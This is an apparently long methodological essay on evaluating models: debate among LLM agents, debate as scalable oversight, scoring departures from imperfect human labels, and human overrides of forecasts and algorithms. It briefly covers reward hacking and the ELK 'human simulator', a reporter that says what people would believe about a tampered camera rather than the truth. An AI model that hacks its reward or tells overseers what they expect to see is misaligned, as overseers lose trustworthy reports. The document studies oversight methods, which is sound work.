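Models often change their answers when they are just asked to think again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this with five GPT-4o agents and 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the 1,040 questions where the agents disagreed and the data were complete, each agent answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the other agents' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

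When the agents reconsidered their answers alone, 130 of the group's majority votes changed from wrong to right and 75 changed from right to wrong, which raised the vote's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.4%. The vote after the agents read each other's reasoning was exactly as accurate. Compared with reconsidering alone, it corrected 107 answers and made another 107 wrong, and it used 57% more tokens. Anyone who compared only the votes before and after debate would have found a highly significant gain of 55 questions and credited it to the exchange of arguments. A vote taken after the agents have reconsidered alone is therefore a better reference for multi-agent debate than their initial vote.

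The control also separates the changes by what prompted them. The table's second row includes a change only if the agent had kept its answer when reconsidering alone. The third row includes a change only if the agent had also kept its answer after seeing the other agents' answers without their reasoning.

| What prompted the change | Changes | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 23.5% | 37.8% |
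| Seeing the others' answers | 960 | 30.7% | 36.4% |
| Seeing their reasoning too | 487 | 34.1% | 30.0% |

When agents change an answer because of other agents' answers, the change is still a sign that the original was wrong. Of the answers that agents kept after reconsidering, 44.7% were right, compared with 30.7% of those they dropped for another agent's answer. Changes that agents made only when they also saw the other agents' reasoning turned slightly more right answers wrong (166) than wrong answers right (146).

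After adjusting for how many peers supported an agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that agents shown only the others' answers adopted right ones about 33% of the time and wrong ones about 24% of the time. This contradicts the assumption that right and wrong answers count equally. But about half of the agents that held firmly to a wrong answer had no peer with the right one, and a single right peer had little influence. When Hao and colleagues controlled what the four peers said, accuracy was 6% with no right peer, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three.

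### Attempts to make multi-agent debate work

If agents mostly follow the majority, their average accuracy can rise without improving the vote. An agent that switches from a wrong minority answer to the majority's correct one becomes more accurate, but the group would have chosen that answer anyway. This probably explains why the other agents' reasoning raised individual accuracy on the disputed questions from 42.2% to 45.9% without improving the vote.

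The same problem makes one promising result hard to interpret. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) gave panels of seven models different starting beliefs, showed them a debate and let them discuss it. Discussion raised individual accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed models and personas, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of identical models. The paper did not test voting with mixed panels, so the discussion may only have moved individual models toward a majority answer that was already right.

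Choi and colleagues tried to steer debate towards correct answers by having agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority, or adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. With Qwen and two rounds of debate, both rules raised average accuracy from about 73% to 76%, still just below the first vote's 76.9%. A version in which agents never abandoned a correct answer reached 82.9% after five rounds. That version needs the correct answers in advance, so it shows only how much accuracy debate loses when agents abandon correct answers.

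Hao and colleagues tested an intervention that made agents less likely to adopt other agents' answers. It prevented good changes as well as bad ones and did not detectably improve accuracy. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) focuses instead on deciding when to overturn the majority, which is sensible because the right answer is often present but outvoted. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) warns that debating agents can also agree unanimously on a wrong answer, so unanimity after a debate is weaker evidence than unanimity among agents that haven't debated.

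These experiments used small or older models. Stronger models may be better at recognising a good argument, but the two controls would still apply to them.

### Judges who lack the evidence

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reports the best-known success of debate as oversight. In its experiment, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. The texts were science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, and each question about them had one right answer and one plausible wrong one. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, within a total of 900 words. They could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that appeared in it.

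There were two baselines. In one, the judge answered without help. In the other, called consultancy, the judge could question a single model that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judge's unaided answers were no better than chance, so nearly all the information in its answers after the debate was new. Its 76% accuracy on two balanced options corresponds to at least 0.14 nats per question. That is roughly ten times what the best-documented AI forecaster added to market prices, but adding information is much easier when the reference contains almost none.

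Comparing debate with a single adviser exaggerates debate's benefits, because a judge who trusts an adviser assigned a random answer to defend will be right only half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the human errors in an earlier consultancy experiment arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. In a debate, a more persuasive model also faces an equally persuasive opponent, and arguing for the right answer turned out to be easier.

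Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, code, logic and images in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate again beat a single adviser, but they warned that this baseline was probably weak for the same reason. They wrote that strong evidence for debate would be a significant advantage over judges who answered directly, which they did not find. On tasks with no hidden text, debate helped only some of the time.

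A debater can supply facts to a judge who lacks the text, and a verified quotation is hard to fake. If the judge can already see everything, debaters can add only computation, for instance by pointing out a step the judge missed. A judge who can't check that step can't tell a true objection from a false one, and the two sides' arguments may cancel out.

### Judges who can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when computation alone is enough. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, there was no critic and the solver defended its own solution, which is a fairer comparison than an adviser who has to defend an assigned answer.

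Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The improvement came mainly from judges who stopped accepting wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the effects were +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither significant.

The critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at recognising errors only in the three successful pairings. Judges in those pairings also checked the solutions themselves in nearly all the verdicts reviewed. In the other two pairings, judges checked less often once a critic had spoken, and one judge's rate fell from between 67% and 82% to between 16% and 31%. The experiment can't show whether the critic's skill or the judge's checking matters more, because there were only five pairings and each had both or neither.

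In the successful pairings, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. The judge may have added nothing to the critic's verdict, although two verdicts can have the same score and still differ on many items. Using the critic's verdict as the reference could test this. Rebuttals seem to have added little, because judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

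These tests measure the quality of single verdicts, but debate might also be useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that models trained through debate exploited flaws in their judge's scoring less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback.

### People who change their minds

In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Others questioned a single adviser instead. The main debate group had 92 people. Another 232 read debates before taking part in group discussions, and the table's middle column also includes the answers they gave before the discussions.

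| | Debate, main group | Debate, all groups | One adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 324 | 80 |
| Wrong to right | 19 | 58 | 16 |
| Right to wrong | 4 | 25 | 18 |
| Right both times | 34 | 132 | 23 |
| Wrong both times | 35 | 109 | 23 |
| Changed answers that had been right | 17% | 30% | 53% |
| Unchanged answers that had been right | 49% | 55% | 50% |

In the main group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Random changes would have produced some of that rise, because people started below 50% and so had more wrong answers to change than right ones. But random changes would have turned four or fewer right answers wrong less than 1% of the time. The larger group started at 48.5%, so random changes would have helped it less, and its members still corrected more than twice as many answers as they changed from right to wrong.

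People with a single adviser changed their answers more often, but without becoming more accurate. They were about as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Counting the changes was much more informative than directly comparing final accuracy (57.6% in the main debate group and 48.8% with one adviser), which would have been inconclusive with so few people.

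*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also compared debate with a single adviser, using claims about COVID-19 and human judges with differing prior beliefs. These judges gained less from debate than the judges in Carro and colleagues' study, but they were more accurate to begin with.

Language models judging the same debates had much less room to improve, because most of them could already answer most of the questions correctly. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 wrong answers and changed 2 right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 5 answers and changed 17 from right to wrong. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, largely because it favoured whichever side spoke first. After a debate, it was right 68% of the time when the true side spoke first and 27% of the time when the true side spoke second.

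### Confidence before and after

An encompassing test would use the judge's confidence as well as the answers. Let q₀ be the probability that the judge gives to answer A before the debate, and q₁ the probability afterwards. The logit regression becomes

log-odds that A is right = a + b·logit(q₀) + c·logit(q₁).

The last two terms equal (b + c)·logit(q₀) + c·[logit(q₁) − logit(q₀)]. So c is the weight to give the change in the judge's view, and b + c is the weight to give the starting view.

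| Coefficients | What they would show |
|---|---|
| c = 0 | The debate added nothing to the judge's first view |
| b = 0, c = 1 | The final probability needs no adjustment |
| b = 0, c between 0 and 1 | The final view includes everything useful in the first, but is overconfident |
| b > 0, c > 0 | The judge gave up something useful, and a mixture of the two views is better |
| b < 0, c > 0 | The final view still leans too heavily on the first |

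If b and c were both 0.5, for example, a judge who moved from 0.60 to 0.90 should have stopped at about 0.79.

None of these debate studies reports this regression. Carro and colleagues have made public the data needed to run it. On their confidence scale, 0 meant no confidence at all, so an analyst would first have to convert the scores to probabilities.

Their published counts allow a cruder version of the test that uses only the answers, coded +1 for A and −1 for B. For the 324 people who read a debate, c is 0.52 and b is −0.33, and the final answers add 0.024 nats of information per person beyond the first answers. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 15.4, far above the threshold of 3.84. For the 80 people with one adviser, the gain of 0.0004 nats is indistinguishable from zero.

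The negative b means that final answers were right more often when people had switched to them (70%) than when they had kept their original answers (55%). Perhaps people switched only when one side made a much stronger case.

The calculation treats the 324 people as independent, but they judged debates on only ten topics, so the true uncertainty is greater. The experiment also had no control group that answered twice without hearing any arguments. In the GPT-4o experiment, that control accounted for the whole gain in the vote. Its absence is less worrying here because people with a single adviser had just as much opportunity to reconsider and didn't improve. Confidence scores would probably be more informative than the answers alone, since people who reported a confidence of 85 or more after a debate were right 75% of the time.

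## How can a model be tested when it disagrees with human labels?

The debate experiments used questions with known answers, so researchers could tell whether a changed answer was better. For many tasks, though, the only answers available are human labels, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source or whether a comment is hateful. Testers then often use the human label as both the reference, R, and the outcome, Y.

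If the labels serve as both the outcome Y and the reference R, no departure can be scored as right. Y − R is zero on every item, so λ is 0, and a model that departs from the labels on a fraction d of items scores 1 − d. Suppose there are two possible answers, the labels are right 90% of the time, and a model is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The model and the labels will agree on 86% of items, so the model will score 86%. A model that copied every label, including the mistakes, would be right 90% of the time but score 100%.

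The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem when a company compares a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) explains that poor agreement could mean the new test is better or worse, and that no statistical method can determine which from the agreement alone. It therefore recommends reporting such results as agreement, not accuracy.

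Labels from a model create the same circularity. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested automated judges of code quality on 54 software directories. Human experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure how well the judges agree with that model.

### The human simulator

A model trained on human labels may learn to predict what people would say instead of what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault, and a prediction model forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. After some sequences, the diamond would be gone, but a tampered camera would still show it. To forecast that picture correctly, the prediction model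 has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People train the reporter by watching videos and labelling the right answers. Two very different reporters could do well in this training:

- A *direct translator* converts the prediction model's representation of events into human terms, so it answers that the diamond is gone.
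- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video, so it answers that the diamond is safe.

When every label is right, both reporters give the same answers, and Christiano and colleagues leave open which one training would produce. When the labels contain human mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes and the direct translator doesn't.

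If R is the person's answer, the human simulator never departs from R, and the direct translator departs only where R is wrong, so a test set whose labels are all right can't distinguish them, however large it is. If people are wrong about 2% of items, only about 20 items in a 1,000-item test can distinguish them, and scoring against the human labels would mark the direct translator wrong on all 20.

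Rewarding departures doesn't solve the problem. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters for more varied answers, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But a reporter could earn this reward by choosing at random among the situations that fit the video, which would make its departures pure noise. Friedl and colleagues (2026) have since formally defined the problem using causal influence diagrams, but a tester still needs items that people got wrong and some other way to find out the truth.

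### Where else the truth can come from

Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later, as with forecasts and some medical decisions. For other tasks, a program can check the answer, such as whether code runs or a calculation is correct. Neither method helps with questions such as whether a summary is misleading.

For those, the usual substitute is the judgment of people with more expertise, more time or more evidence than the original labellers. These people also make mistakes, but their judgment helps if they make fewer mistakes than the labellers, and different ones.

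Experimenters can also make the labeller wrong in known ways, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, which used a small model as the supervisor. In the vault example, a tester could stage tampering that the people watching the video can't detect. The planted mistakes need to resemble real ones and follow a pattern that a human simulator could learn. If a tester changes labels at random, nothing about an item predicts whether its label is wrong, so a model can't learn to make the same mistakes on new items.

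### Checking only the disagreements

Expert time is expensive, so testers often ask experts only about the items on which the model and the label disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis. In the 1990s they used it to evaluate DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia, which could detect infections that older tests missed. When the new and old tests disagreed, the researchers used a further test to resolve the disagreement, then recalculated the new test's accuracy from the revised results.

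Hadgu (1996) objected in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that this makes the new test look too good even when the deciding test is perfect. A worked example in the FDA guidance, with 220 subjects and a deciding test that is always right, shows why.

| | Subjects | New test right | Older test right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests agree | 211 | 204 | 204 |
| Tests disagree | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| True total | 220 | 212 (96.4%) | 205 (93.2%) |
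| Total from discrepant analysis | 220 | 219 (99.5%) | 212 (96.4%) |

Discrepant analysis counts both tests as correct on all 211 cases where they agree, although both were wrong on seven of them. This overstates each test's number of correct results by seven. The difference between the two numbers is still correct because it depends only on the cases where the tests disagree.

Discrepant analysis distorts other measures more. The new test detected 44 of the 51 people who had the condition, a sensitivity of 86.3%. Discrepant analysis gives 45 out of 46, or 97.8%, mainly because it counts as healthy six people with the condition whom both tests missed. It also changes the new test's advantage in sensitivity from 7.8 percentage points to 8.7. The FDA therefore accepts that a perfect deciding test can show which of two tests is right more often, but not how much better that test is at detecting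 the condition.

The dispute that followed Hadgu's article included Green, Black and Johnson's *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (1998). One issue was whether discrepant analysis might be less misleading than scoring a new test directly against a flawed older one, which usually makes a good new test look worse than it is. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that discrepant analysis usually makes the new test look better than it is. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, concluded that either method can be closer to the truth, depending on how the errors are distributed.

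FDA is more critical, noting that even a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement, because revising the results can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. In the example, flipping a coin for each of the nine disagreements would raise the new test's apparent score from 95.9% to about 98%.

Some researchers still report accuracy this way. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* compared Xpert, a chlamydia test, with a rival test. They disagreed on 11 urine samples, and DNA sequencing supported Xpert on only three. The study nevertheless gives Xpert a sensitivity of 100% "after discrepant resolution", which assumes that the two tests never missed the same infection. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated the disagreements but left its accuracy figures unchanged, which is safer.

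The remedy is to check some of the agreements too. Hawkins and colleagues give an invented example with 3,000 specimens, in which the new test detects 90% of the cases the older test calls positive. They divide the specimens into four groups by the two tests' results and apply a perfect deciding test to 200 random specimens from each group. Multiplying each group's rate of true positives by its share of all specimens gives the new test a sensitivity of 95.6%, with a margin of about 1.4 points. Discrepant analysis would have given 98.6%. Their method needed 800 of the expensive checks, whereas an ordinary random sample would have needed about 1,450 for the same precision.

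### When the adjudicator is wrong

Few tasks have a perfect adjudicator. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model is right on a fraction a of the disagreements, and the adjudicator is right with probability s whichever side is right. The adjudicator will then side with the model on a fraction

a·s + (1 − a)(1 − s)

of the disagreements. If the model is right on 40% and the adjudicator is right 80% of the time, the apparent win rate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%.

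Random mistakes like these pull the win rate towards 50% but never past it, so with enough data the tester will still correctly identify which side is more accurate. If s is known, the tester can recover the true win rate by subtracting 1 − s from the apparent one and dividing by 2s − 1, which here gives (0.44 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.40. But dividing by 0.60 makes the standard error 1.67 times as large, so the tester needs about 2.8 times as many disagreements for the same precision.

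An adjudicator's random mistakes are more misleading when the question is whether the model's departures flag wrong labels. If 10% of labels are wrong and the model departs at random, it will be right on 10% of its departures, but the same adjudicator will side with it on 26%. If the 10% error rate is known, 26% looks like good evidence that the departures are informative. Having the adjudicator also check a sample of agreements prevents this false conclusion, because the adjudicator will reject about 26% of those labels too.

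An adjudicator who shares the model's mistakes can reverse the result. Suppose the model is again right on 40% of the disagreements. The adjudicator sides with the model 95% of the time when the model is right, but sides with the label only 65% of the time when the label is right. The model's apparent win rate is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 59%, so it seems better than the labels when it is worse. The adjudicator is right on 77% of these items overall, almost as often as the one who made random mistakes. The tester therefore needs to measure the adjudicator's accuracy separately on items where the model is right and items where the label is right.

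An adjudicator that resembles the system under test is likely to make the same mistakes. *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* used a third DNA test to settle 52 disagreements between a new test for sexually transmitted infections and the reference tests. The third test supported the new test in 34 cases. But it used the same DNA preparation as the new test, so if the DNA had degraded, both could have missed the infection.

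Model judges raise the same concern. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that similarity between models weakens their ability to oversee one another. It pairs judges with dozens of models, including some from the judge's own family. A judge trained on much the same text as the model may mark the model's wrong answer as correct, and using several such judges won't help if they all make that mistake.

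*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for the judge's true and false positive rates when estimating a model's quality, and can allow those rates to differ between kinds of output. Such corrections can handle shared mistakes, but only if the tester has measured or can put limits on those rates for the model being tested, because a judge's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's.

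### What happened when experts re-labelled benchmarks

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for wrong labels in four datasets that label whether a text is factually consistent with its source. They took 160 items from each dataset and averaged the answers of four language models, including GPT-4, over four prompts. Two of the paper's authors then separately judged the items on which this ensemble disagreed with the original label, without seeing the label or the ensemble's answer, and discussed any differences afterwards.

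The last column of the table comes from dividing the share of wrong labels by the share of disagreements.

| Dataset | Ensemble disagreed with label | Label found wrong | Ensemble right when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact verification (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

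Nahum and colleagues conclude that many of the models' supposed errors were errors in the labels. But the ensemble was right in only about 46% of all disagreements, slightly less often than the original labels. When it gave an answer other than the label a probability above 95%, more than two-thirds of the labels were wrong.

This is discrepant analysis, because the experts checked only disagreements. The 13% of labels they found to be wrong is therefore a minimum for these 640 items, and the models' corrected accuracies are probably too high, including GPT-4's, which rose from 73% to 83%.

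The ranking on the corrected labels is harder to trust. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that Nahum and colleagues had trained on other items from these datasets, fell from second place to eighth out of nine, and its accuracy dropped from 76% to 73%. One would expect this from a model that had learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes, as a human simulator would. But another version of DeBERTa, which was first trained on a related task and then given the same training, stayed at 87%.

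The method also favours models that resemble the ensemble. If the ensemble repeated an annotator's mistake, nobody checked the label, so a model that gave the right answer was marked wrong. The ensemble included GPT-4 but not DeBERTa. Checking a random sample of the labels the ensemble agreed with would have shown how much this mattered.

The study also shows how much the choice of adjudicator matters. Before discussion, the two experts agreed on 75.7% of the items they judged. If they were equally accurate and their mistakes were independent, each was right about 86% of the time. Discussion raised their agreement to 93.2%, but this increase is weak evidence of their accuracy because they were no longer working independently. On the disputed items, crowd workers agreed with one another no more than expected by chance (κ = −0.004, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so using them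 as adjudicators would have been close to choosing labels at random.

### Can a model replace a human annotator?

Some researchers avoid the need for true labels by asking whether a model is as good as one more annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people who label the same items:

1. Set one annotator aside.
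2. On each item, see whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model does at least as well as the annotator, after an allowance for the model's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.1 when the annotators are crowd workers and 0.2 when they are experts.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them, after a correction for multiple tests.

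Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models and ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Nearly every model failed when the allowance was below 0.05 and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3, so the result depends heavily on the allowance.

Passing the test doesn't show that a model is right when it disagrees with people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a model that always gives the annotators' majority vote gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing judges, so no model could score higher than a human simulator that predicted the majority. They treat whether a model outperforms people as a separate question, which requires true labels and no allowance for cost.

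A model can even do well with answers that barely vary. In one dataset, people rating how consistent summaries were with their sources gave the top score 89% of the time. A small Mistral model also gave mostly top scores and passed easily, while the other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time and did much worse. But across all the ratings in that dataset, the Mistral model's scores correlated at only 0.12 with people's.

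*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to datasets in which different people labelled different items. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, a model passes if the data show that it increases disagreement by less than 10%. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed with step-by-step prompting and 95 passed with each model's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets. In 49 of the 71 passes, the model's labels increased agreement.

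Omar and colleagues also checked whether more accurate models are more likely to pass the test. In simulations with 200 items and known answers, 98% of models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed, as did fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. They then used CIFAR-10H, an image dataset with many human labels and an accepted right answer for each image. The average annotator was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

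Agreement is a good guide to accuracy on images like these because people rarely make the same mistake, but it can mislead when they do. If 70% of people share a misconception, the majority of three annotators will be wrong 78% of the time, and a model that gives the right answer will usually reduce agreement. Omar and colleagues say that biases shared by people and models limit every test based on human labels. When they simulated such a bias, the test still accepted fewer than 5% of the worse models, but this doesn't mean the test can determine who is right when a model and most people disagree. In another simulation, with two groups of annotators who held different views, models that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated.

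### A procedure for testing departures from labels

A tester who wants to know whether a model's departures from human labels are right can combine these remedies:

1. Fix the question and the criteria for a right answer before looking at any results.
2. Collect the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, and shuffle them together.
3. Have at least two adjudicators answer each item independently and from scratch, without seeing the label or the model's answer. They need more expertise, time or evidence than the original labellers had, and should not be models related to the one under test.
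4. Mix in items with known answers that are about as hard as the others. Some should be items that the model gets wrong, and some items that human labellers get wrong, so that the tester can estimate the adjudicators' error rate for each kind.
5. Correct the results for those error rates, then weight the agreements and disagreements by how common they are.

Mixing in some items on which the model and the label agree also stops the adjudicators from assuming that every item is disputed. Showing them the model's arguments, as in debate, might help adjudicators who lack the evidence, but would also reveal the model's answer. Items that the adjudicators can't decide should stay in the results. The tester can calculate the results twice, counting these items first for the model and then for the label, much as FDA suggests for unclear test results.

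Suppose a model answers 1,000 items, each with two possible answers, and disagrees with the human labels on 100. Adjudicators judge all 100 disagreements and 200 of the 900 agreements. On items with known answers, they are right 90% of the time, whether the model or the label is correct. They side with the model on 42 of the disagreements and reject the shared answer on 32 of the 200 agreements they judge.

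| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong where the model departs | 42% | 40% |
| Label wrong where the model agrees | 16% | 7.5% |

The labels' estimated accuracy is 0.9 × 92.5% + 0.1 × 60% = 89.3%, and the model's is 87.3%. Discrepant analysis would have given 95.8% and 94.2%. The two-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the model may be as accurate as the labels. But the model's departures clearly help identify wrong labels, since 40% of labels are wrong where the model disagrees and 7.5% where it agrees, a much larger gap than chance would explain. The sample of agreements is the main source of uncertainty about the two accuracies. Only 200 agreements were checked, so the 7.5% could be anything from about 1% to 14%.

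Checking more agreements is expensive, so testers may want a model judge to check most of them while experts check a random sample to correct the judge's errors. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, each expert label is then worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels for estimating the model's accuracy. Suppose the model is right on a fraction p of items, where p is at least half, and the judge is right no more often than the model. Then, unless the judge's verdicts are so bad that they are useful in reverse, 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2p, so the judge can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

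If p is 0.9, each expert label is worth at most 1.8 labels. To reach that limit, the judge must catch all the model's errors and wrongly reject an equal number of right answers. A judge that approved everything would also be right 90% of the time, but it wouldn't save any expert labels. A judge that was right 98% of the time could make each expert label worth about five, but such a judge may not exist for the most capable models.

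## Do people who overrule a forecast or an algorithm add information?

Many organisations let someone overrule a forecast or an algorithm, in the hope that this person knows something that it leaves out. The forecast or recommendation is then the reference, and we test the person's final answer against it. The same applies to anyone who oversees an AI system.

### The Federal Reserve and its staff

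The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its members see the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff before publishing their own, so they could simply copy them. They also know more than the staff about their own intentions. Christina and David Romer tested in 2008 whether the committee improved on the staff, using an encompassing regression with free weights:

outcome = a + b·(staff forecast) + c·(committee forecast) + error.

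*A defence of the FOMC* (Ellison and Sargent, 2009) summarises the Romers' results before disputing what they mean. For inflation and unemployment, b was close to 1 and c close to 0, and the staff had the lower mean squared error. The committee's departures from the staff forecasts also predicted unusually tight or loose policy, so the committee seemed to be acting on forecasts that added nothing to the staff's. The Romers suggested that the staff present policy options with their likely results and the committee only choose among them.

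Ellison and Sargent accept the regression but argue that the committee was not publishing its best guesses. In their model, the committee suspects that the staff's economic model is wrong. It imagines an opponent who distorts that model to do as much damage as possible, at a cost that rises with the size of the distortion, and it chooses the policy that holds up best. Its published forecast is what would happen under the distorted model. The committee knows nothing that the staff doesn't, so c should be zero. Ellison and Sargent simulated 68 periods of such an economy and ran the Romers' regression on the results, with these estimates (standard errors in brackets):

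| | Weight on staff | Weight on committee | Staff's squared error | Committee's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.22 (0.42) | −0.16 (0.24) | 3.36 | 4.26 |
| Unemployment | 1.02 (0.45) | −0.15 (0.26) | 2.80 | 3.34 |

A committee that behaved sensibly could therefore have produced the Romers' results, but it is less clear that the real committee behaved this way. Its inflation forecasts were on average 0.13 percentage points higher than the staff's, which fits a worst case, but its unemployment forecasts were 0.06 points lower. Ellison and Sargent reply that low unemployment combined with high inflation can signal worse trouble later. Their model reproduces both averages, but this is weak evidence because they chose two parameters to fit those two numbers.

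Comparing errors makes sense only if both forecasts are best guesses, but the regression assumes much less. If the committee had private information and always added half a point to its inflation forecast out of caution, the constant would absorb the half point and c would still be positive. A c near zero therefore suggests that the published forecasts contained little extra information about the outcome, whatever their purpose. It doesn't show that the committee made bad decisions; Ellison and Sargent quote Vincent Reinhart, a former senior Fed official, as saying that its members "can be bad forecasters and good policymakers".

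There are two other reasons for caution. With standard errors like those in the simulation, the test could easily miss a useful weight of 0.3. And the committee can make its own forecasts wrong by foreseeing inflation and raising interest rates in time to prevent it.

Christina Romer told the Minneapolis Fed in an interview that the study was a first pass at the topic with limited data. The result may also have been specific to its period. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years, and by more when economic conditions were bad or uncertain.

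### Overrides that hide the outcome

Researchers can eventually compare any inflation forecast with actual inflation. But if a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that defendant would have committed a crime or missed a court date. Researchers can therefore observe outcomes only for disagreements in which the judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm would have detained.

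*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied this problem with 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation, and could overrule it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Because the algorithm recommended release in 84% of cases, slightly more than half of all overrides were detentions, where no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

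Guessing the missing outcomes doesn't work because the result depends too much on the guess. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is 98% if every detained defendant would have behaved well if released, and zero if every one would have misbehaved.

Angelova and colleagues instead made use of the fact that the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so that all the judges faced similar defendants. Their method has four steps:

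1. Take all defendants with risk scores below some cutoff. For each judge, find the share released and the share of those released who went on to misbehave.
2. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how many defendants below the cutoff would misbehave if judges released them all.
3. Repeat this for other cutoffs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
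4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The last step separates skill from leniency, because a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers to release more of them will match the algorithm's misconduct rate.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 points), and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random (standard error 14 points).

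The comparison with random release is surprising but uncertain. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained would have misbehaved. But the 14.7% is uncertain by about two points either way, which makes the 9% uncertain by about 12 points. The detained may have been just as risky as the released, or somewhat riskier. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more secure. At least 87% of judges still did worse than it when Angelova and colleagues extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants.

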